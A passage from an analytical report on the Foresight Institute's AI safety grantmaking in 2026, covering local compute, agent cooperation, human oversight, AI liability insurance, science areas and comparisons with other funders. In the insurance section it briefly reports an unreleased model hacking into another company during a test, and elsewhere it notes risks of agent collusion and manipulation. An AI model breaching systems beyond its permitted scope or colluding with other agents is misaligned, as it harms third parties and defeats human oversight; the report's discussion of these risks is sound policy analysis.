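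Foresight partly accepts the objection, writing that open computing "can be dangerous in some ways" but that centralization has its own risks. Both points are true, but the case for local compute is stronger for some kinds than for others. Most of the danger comes from the released model, because a criminal who has it can already buy or rent hardware. A cluster at a Node, used by researchers Foresight has checked, adds little to that danger and lets them test models without a company's permission. Cheap clusters in millions of homes would put far more AI use beyond anyone's supervision. Foresight asked for a plan to sell them at scale, yet none of its example projects for local compute deals with misuse.

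### Cooperating agents and human control

The second part of the call began with cooperation among many AI agents, which Foresight had funded since 2023. Foresight now expected AI to help much larger groups of people and machines deliberate and work together, but warned that systems that make cooperation easier could also make collusion and manipulation easier. It therefore sought ways for agents to share credit for joint work and check on each other without a central authority. One example deliverable was a tool that uses AI to improve collective decisions.

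Foresight was particularly interested in the AI researcher Andrew Critch's idea that people and machines should agree on boundaries nobody may cross, such as those around a person, a community or a computer system. Designers usually try instead to combine everyone's preferences into one goal, which is hard when people and machines want very different things. Boundaries leave each party something safe to fall back on if cooperation fails. But they protect the weak only if somebody can stop the strong from crossing them, and some are hard to place, such as the point at which an AI's persuasion becomes an intrusion.

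Foresight also asked when people should keep control of decisions that AI could make. It thinks control is worth keeping where it improves results, where people have a right to it even if performance suffers somewhat, and where giving it up would be irreversible. Elsewhere, insisting on control may waste AI's benefits or create "oversight theatre", where a person formally approves decisions without really supervising them. One project it suggested was a set of evidence-based rules for when human oversight improves results and when it makes them worse.

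Researchers can test whether a doctor improves an AI's diagnoses by comparing results with and without the doctor, but they can't run that test on an irreversible transfer of power because they couldn't undo a bad outcome. If evidence from ordinary tasks showed that people added little, it might even mislead governments or companies into handing AI the decisions where a mistake would be permanent.

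### Insurance as a check on AI companies

Insurance was the call's most novel subject. Foresight based its argument on two events in the summer of 2026. In the first, an unreleased model hacked into another company during a test, and nobody had to file an incident report. This was probably the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated that breach. In the second, the US Department of Commerce put export controls on two models with little notice, and researchers lost access overnight. Foresight concluded that the public depends too much on what AI companies choose to reveal, and that government intervention can be abrupt and opaque. It hopes insurers could provide a check independent of both the companies and the government.

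The process would start with liability. If the law makes an AI company pay for the harm it causes, the company has a reason to buy insurance. The insurer then has a financial reason to assess the risk. It can demand to see the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the company's security practices, how staff use unreleased models, and its record of accidents and near-misses. Reckless companies would pay more than careful ones or find no insurer at all, so safety would save a company money every year, even if it never had a serious accident.

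Each step can fail. Companies have little reason to buy insurance unless they are liable for damage or the law requires them to be insured. Insurers normally set prices from long records of similar losses, which do not exist for advanced AI. They also rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, but a flaw in one popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Foresight acknowledged that basic questions remain open, including how to estimate the damage and who would make companies pay.

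The hardest problem is a loss larger than anyone could pay. Suppose an AI project has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion a year. If the company and its insurer could pay at most $100 billion between them, their own expected loss is only $100 million a year. Halving the risk would be worth $5 billion a year to the world but $50 million to them, so they would refuse to spend $1 billion on a safety measure that did so. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim.

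Foresight invited work on several responses. In a developer mutual, AI companies would insure one another, which would give each a reason to watch its rivals' safety, but they could pay out only what they had pooled. Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside investors, who receive a high rate of interest but lose what they lent if a specified disaster happens. The bonds' price could also show how likely investors think a disaster is. It would be a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because an investor who expects to die in the disaster has no reason to worry about losing the money.

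Liability for near-misses deals with the problem more directly, because the company pays while it still exists. In the example above, suppose there are 100 near-misses for every catastrophe. A penalty of $100 billion for each near-miss would bring the company's expected cost back to $10 billion a year. Foresight cites earlier work on this idea by the economist Robin Hanson and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil. But courts might be reluctant to impose a huge penalty for an accident that hurt few people, nobody knows the ratio of near-misses to catastrophes, and companies would have a strong reason to hide their near-misses. Foresight also expects near-misses to provide a warning only "if we are lucky".

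Near-misses are therefore the most important part of insurance for a program concerned with existential risk. Ordinary cover can encourage companies to prevent fraud, data leaks and other losses that an insurer could pay for, but it gives them little extra reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Foresight suggested developing a method for insurers to judge an AI company's risk and set a price. This would help with both ordinary cover and near-misses, since the same inspection could uncover near-misses. A grant could pay for designing the method, but legislators or courts would have to create the liability that makes companies use it.

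### Science for a future that goes well

The third part of the call covered nanotechnology, brain emulation, and ways to replace or preserve the body. The Foresight Institute argues that nanotechnology is underfunded because it involves too many disciplines for universities and is too early for venture capital. Researchers have made progress with proteins, folded DNA and microscopes that can move atoms, but have not combined these methods to build molecular machines that do useful work. Foresight wanted AI to help design, simulate and build such machines. It gave simulation software for realistic nanomachines as an example, and also welcomed work on defenses against misuse.

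The main problem for whole brain emulation is the cost of mapping and preserving brains and of collecting data that models can learn from. Foresight sought work on both detailed emulations and cheaper lo-fi ones, including less expensive brain imaging. It had played down detailed emulation in 2025, and bringing it back loosened the program's focus on quick results.

The last area addressed the risk that people alive now will die before medicine can help them. Foresight sought replacements for aging tissue and organs, improvements on normal human abilities, and biostasis (preserving organs or whole people so that doctors can revive them later). An organ bank was one possible project.

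Foresight's case for this part assumes that the transition to highly capable AI goes well. In that case, it writes, "solving longevity might not be that difficult", and the task now is to help people live long enough to benefit. This is a coherent argument for biostasis, but a weaker one for other longevity research and for nanotechnology, because the same advanced AI could presumably do most of that work later and faster. If the transition goes badly, none of these projects will do much good, and they do nothing to make it go well, except for brain emulation, which Foresight still presents as an alternative to misaligned AI.

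Royes's *Today is a big day for Foresight* adds the defense that safety and science projects share infrastructure and methods, so progress in one often helps the other. This is plausible for AI research agents or private computing, but it is hard to see how better organ preservation would help anyone control an AI.

The terms of the call made the mismatch worse. Foresight dropped the exemption for longevity and nanotechnology, so under its published criteria even a proposal for an organ bank is now assessed on how much it would reduce existential risk from AI. Foresight also reversed the order of grant sizes. Human control and AI insurance would receive the smaller grants, while nanotechnology and biostasis joined the areas eligible for larger ones. The reason may simply be that laboratory work costs more than policy research, but Foresight is still offering less to two of the subjects closest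 to AI safety.

### Open results and the first Node grantees

Foresight required grantees under the autumn call to release their code, data and other results as open source. Earlier in 2026 it had only preferred this and had allowed exceptions for specific reasons. The requirement fits the program's aim of spreading knowledge beyond a few companies, and it lets others check the work. It is a poor fit for some projects Foresight asked for, such as inspecting AI companies without revealing their secrets. The published terms include no exception for results that would be dangerous to release.

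Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists six Node grantees but does not describe their projects. They are Jeremy Leitz, Sagar Khavnekar, Richard Csaky, Patricia Craja, Julian Fleck and Jasmine Li. The list is probably incomplete, because Royes also names Aurélien Nicolas of Inversed as a Berlin grantee. Nicolas is working on cryptographic identities for AI agents, so that people can hold someone accountable when agents pass data to each other. Naomi Brockwell of the Ludlow Institute, whom Foresight lists among its earlier grantees, became a resident of the San Francisco Node and taught a class on privacy in Berlin in May.

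Foresight expected to take about three months to review the applications it received by October 31, so decisions are due around the end of January 2027. It does not appear to have announced any awards by early December.

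## How the program compares with other AI safety funders

Foresight is a small funder even within AI safety. Its program paid out about $1.5 million in 2024, whereas Coefficient Giving funds the nonprofit Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, according to Stan. Redwood studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Coefficient Giving has helped the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz give away over a billion dollars, according to Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026).

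Several other programs are closer to Foresight's in size or subject. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which published its latest full results in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute and backed by governments, companies and charities, announced its first awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The AI Safety Fund pools money from large AI companies and philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, manages the fund and named its latest recipients in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

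The Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and three other funders issued a joint call in 2026, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Manifund instead gives individual experts, called regrantors, their own budgets. It lists all their grants in *Where regrantors give*.

| Funder | Total | Usual grant | Subjects | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | $4.5–5.5 million a year announced for 2025; about $3 million for early 2026 | $30,000–$100,000 in the autumn 2026 call | Local compute, coordination, AI-first science | Staff, then unnamed advisors | Grantees, without amounts |
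| Coefficient Giving, forecasting call | $8–10 million planned, before it cut the number of projects | $100,000–$1 million | AI for forecasting and sound reasoning | Its forecasting staff | Amount and purpose of many grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.33 million recommended | About $240,000 (median) | Mostly AI safety | Twelve recommenders and Tallinn | Recipients, amounts and purposes |
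| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £27 million available | Not stated | AI alignment | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | All 60 projects |
| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million awarded to 11 grantees | About $450,000 (average) | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content | Not stated | Recipients and project titles |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, joint call | Not stated | Up to $1 million | Groups of AI agents | The joint funders | Decisions due in autumn 2026 |
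| Manifund, 2025 cycle | $2.0 million granted | About $14,000 (average) | The regrantor's choice, mostly AI safety | One regrantor at a time | Decider, amount and often reasons |

The totals cover different stages of spending. About $9.7 million of SFF's recommendations depended on recipients raising matching donations. The £27 million is for the whole Alignment Project, which plans another round.

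Foresight's usual grants are larger than most of Manifund's but smaller than those of the institutional funders. They suit a prototype or a few months of one person's work better than a university group. Foresight also accepts applications from companies and independent researchers, whom some larger programs exclude or place extra requirements on. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's call, for example, companies can't lead projects and independent researchers need a nonprofit to manage the money.

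Foresight publishes less about its grants than SFF or Manifund does. Manifund's regrantors put their names on their grants, often explain them, and sometimes disclose connections to the recipients. For example, Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and noted that Lightcone was collaborating with the AI Futures Project, where Mangla works.

### Advisors or competing recommenders

Foresight first chooses its subjects. Its staff then filter the applications and send the strong ones to technical advisors. Choosing the subjects first makes it easier to find a suitable specialist for each proposal, but an applicant must convince the staff before any specialist sees the proposal. Foresight doesn't explain what it does when advisors disagree.

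SFF has a formal method for handling disagreement. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each project, which normally falls as the project receives more. For example, a recommender with $150,000 to give might think the first $100,000 would do the most good at project A and the next $50,000 at project B, and would plan to divide the money that way. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, deciding how much money to entrust to one before he would rather fund another's next choices. Software combines these judgments and simulates different ways of dividing the money. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

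Under this system a project needs only a few strong supporters. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Nearly all of it came from the three recommenders on SFF's "Freedom Track", while the three on its "Fairness Track" recommended nothing for the institute. SFF also simulated an average recommender, which allocated no money to the institute and $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI. Averaging tends to favor proposals that nobody dislikes, so a funder that wants risky projects, as Foresight does, has good reason to let one enthusiastic reviewer outweigh the others.

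SFF's method takes recommenders a lot of time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that they handled over 200 applications in the 2026 round and were expected to spend about 30 hours. That averages about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, usually spent more time than expected but still thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

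### A second chance through Lightcone Commons

Applicants to Foresight's autumn 2026 call could allow Foresight to share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets other donors use SFF's method. Habryka launched the platform in the summer of 2026, and it belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. Evaluators rank projects, and donors can follow evaluators they trust or choose projects themselves.

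Donors who like the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Suppose one donor is giving $2 million and wants a project to have $60,000, while another is giving $1 million and wants it to have $90,000. The $2 million donor pays $40,000 of the first $60,000 and the other pays $20,000, plus the remaining $30,000. This gives donors less reason to wait for someone else to pay.

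Donors normally pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 2% going to evaluators and 3% to the platform. By comparison, the Foresight Institute planned to spend 20% of the money it sought through Manifund on administration and evaluating results.

Habryka expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round. The donors included Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, an established AI risk funder, which was contributing about $2 million. Lightcone Commons has since announced that it has decided the first round's grants. Foresight's call closed too late for that round. Lightcone Commons' next recommendations are due around January 22, 2027, about when Foresight expects to make its own decisions.

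Sharing an application with the platform could help a good project that is too expensive for Foresight. But Foresight says only that it "may" share "selected applications", and evaluators don't have to read everything. Researchers can apply to the platform directly by answering four questions, so Foresight's offer mainly saves them from filling in a second form. By default, all the platform's donors and evaluators can see a proposal, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. Researchers therefore don't have to approach each donor separately, but one influential evaluator's mistake could put off several donors.

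### Are Foresight's areas neglected?

In 2023 the Foresight Institute described its first three areas as "potentially under-explored". By autumn 2026 it more confidently called its new areas "largely neglected". The claim is now true of only some areas.

Measuring AI's hacking skills is no longer a neglected area of security research. Good Ventures gave Dawn Song's group $3.39 million for such work, and the AI Safety Fund supports cybersecurity evaluations at the University of Illinois and Morgan State University. These grants do not fund Foresight's original idea of rebuilding computer systems around least authority. When Foresight dropped security as a separate area in autumn 2026, it left a crowded field, but the rebuilding work may still need money.

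Research on cooperation among AIs has attracted much more funding since 2023. Grants under the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call can be up to ten times as large as Foresight's $100,000 grants. The Frontier Model Forum lists two more projects, on decentralized oversight of networks of agents and on how sanctions might regulate their behavior. The Alignment Project also supports the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, whose work on incentives and information is close to the game theory that Foresight originally sought. Foresight was fairly early to this subject but can no longer call it neglected, except perhaps for narrow topics such as boundaries between people and machines.

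AI for forecasting has become more neglected because Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder than Foresight, is leaving the field. It had planned to spend nearly twice Foresight's whole announced budget for 2025 on its forecasting call. Some other funding remains, as SFF recommended $750,000 for Metaculus in 2025 and Ought sponsors a fund for similar work, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Still, Foresight dropped forecasting as an area only months after Coefficient Giving began to leave, which is odd for a program that looks for neglected subjects.

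Human control of AI has at least one other specialist funder, the Cosmos Institute. *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees* describes its fast grants for projects on human autonomy and truth-seeking, which overlap with Foresight's questions about when people should keep making decisions. AI insurance seems more neglected, since none of the other calls in the table lists it as a subject.

Among Foresight's original areas, brain emulation has the strongest case for being neglected by other AI safety funders. The closest equivalent at another one seems to be the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 theme round on "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment", which is much broader. Public science agencies fund a good deal of brain mapping, but as neuroscience rather than as a route to safe AI. Other AI safety funders may have chosen not to fund emulation because they doubt it can arrive in time, so the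 lack of money doesn't show that more would be well spent.

Grants for local compute are harder to judge because businesses might supply it without them. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks whether a market failure makes businesses unlikely to solve a problem, and it would be useful for Foresight to ask the same. If ordinary people would buy a home cluster at a profitable price, investors could pay to develop it. Grants make more sense for what sellers have little reason to provide, such as open designs that competitors can copy. Researchers who only need computing time have other options, including Thinking Machines Lab's credits, though the company controls those machines.

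Other areas could soon become crowded too. Stan reports that in September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI completed their planned stock market listings. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be about $400 million a year, many times Foresight's largest announced budget.

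### What outsiders think of Foresight

Few outsiders seem to have published assessments of Foresight as a grantmaker. The nearest thing is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation that Foresight itself receive $175,000, with $142,000 from the Freedom Track, $33,000 from the Main Track, and nothing from the Fairness Track or the simulated average recommender. This is a modest endorsement, since the amount was below the round's median. The recommendation was for general support, so it may reflect the recommenders' views of Foresight's workshops or fellowships as much as its AI safety grants.

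The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* includes money to expand Foresight's Existential Hope program, but this is little evidence of how well Foresight chooses AI safety projects. Mowshowitz and other participants in SFF's process have criticized it publicly, while people who have worked inside Foresight's process have not given it comparable public scrutiny.

### Shared recipients and shared credit

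Several of Foresight's grantees also receive money from larger funders. Foresight paid FAR AI $107,110 in 2024. In 2025, SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR AI, including a $719,000 pledge to match other donations, and the AI Safety Fund also gave it a grant. MATS Research received $70,000 from Foresight in 2024, and SFF recommended $289,000 for it in 2025. AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, appears on Foresight's list of past grantees. Manifund's regrantors gave it $97,000 in their 2025 cycle, and SFF recommended $170,000 for Sage, the nonprofit that runs it.

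None of these funders can take full credit for a recipient's results. Even a Foresight grant for a particular project may change less than it seems to. If FAR AI would otherwise have paid for the project from its general funds, Foresight's money in effect supports whatever FAR AI does with the savings.

Foresight deserves the most credit when nobody else would have funded the project, or when its grant came early enough to help the project win larger support, as may have happened with CyberGym. Many of these cases would be much easier to identify if Foresight published the date and amount of each grant, along with the recipient's other funding at the time.
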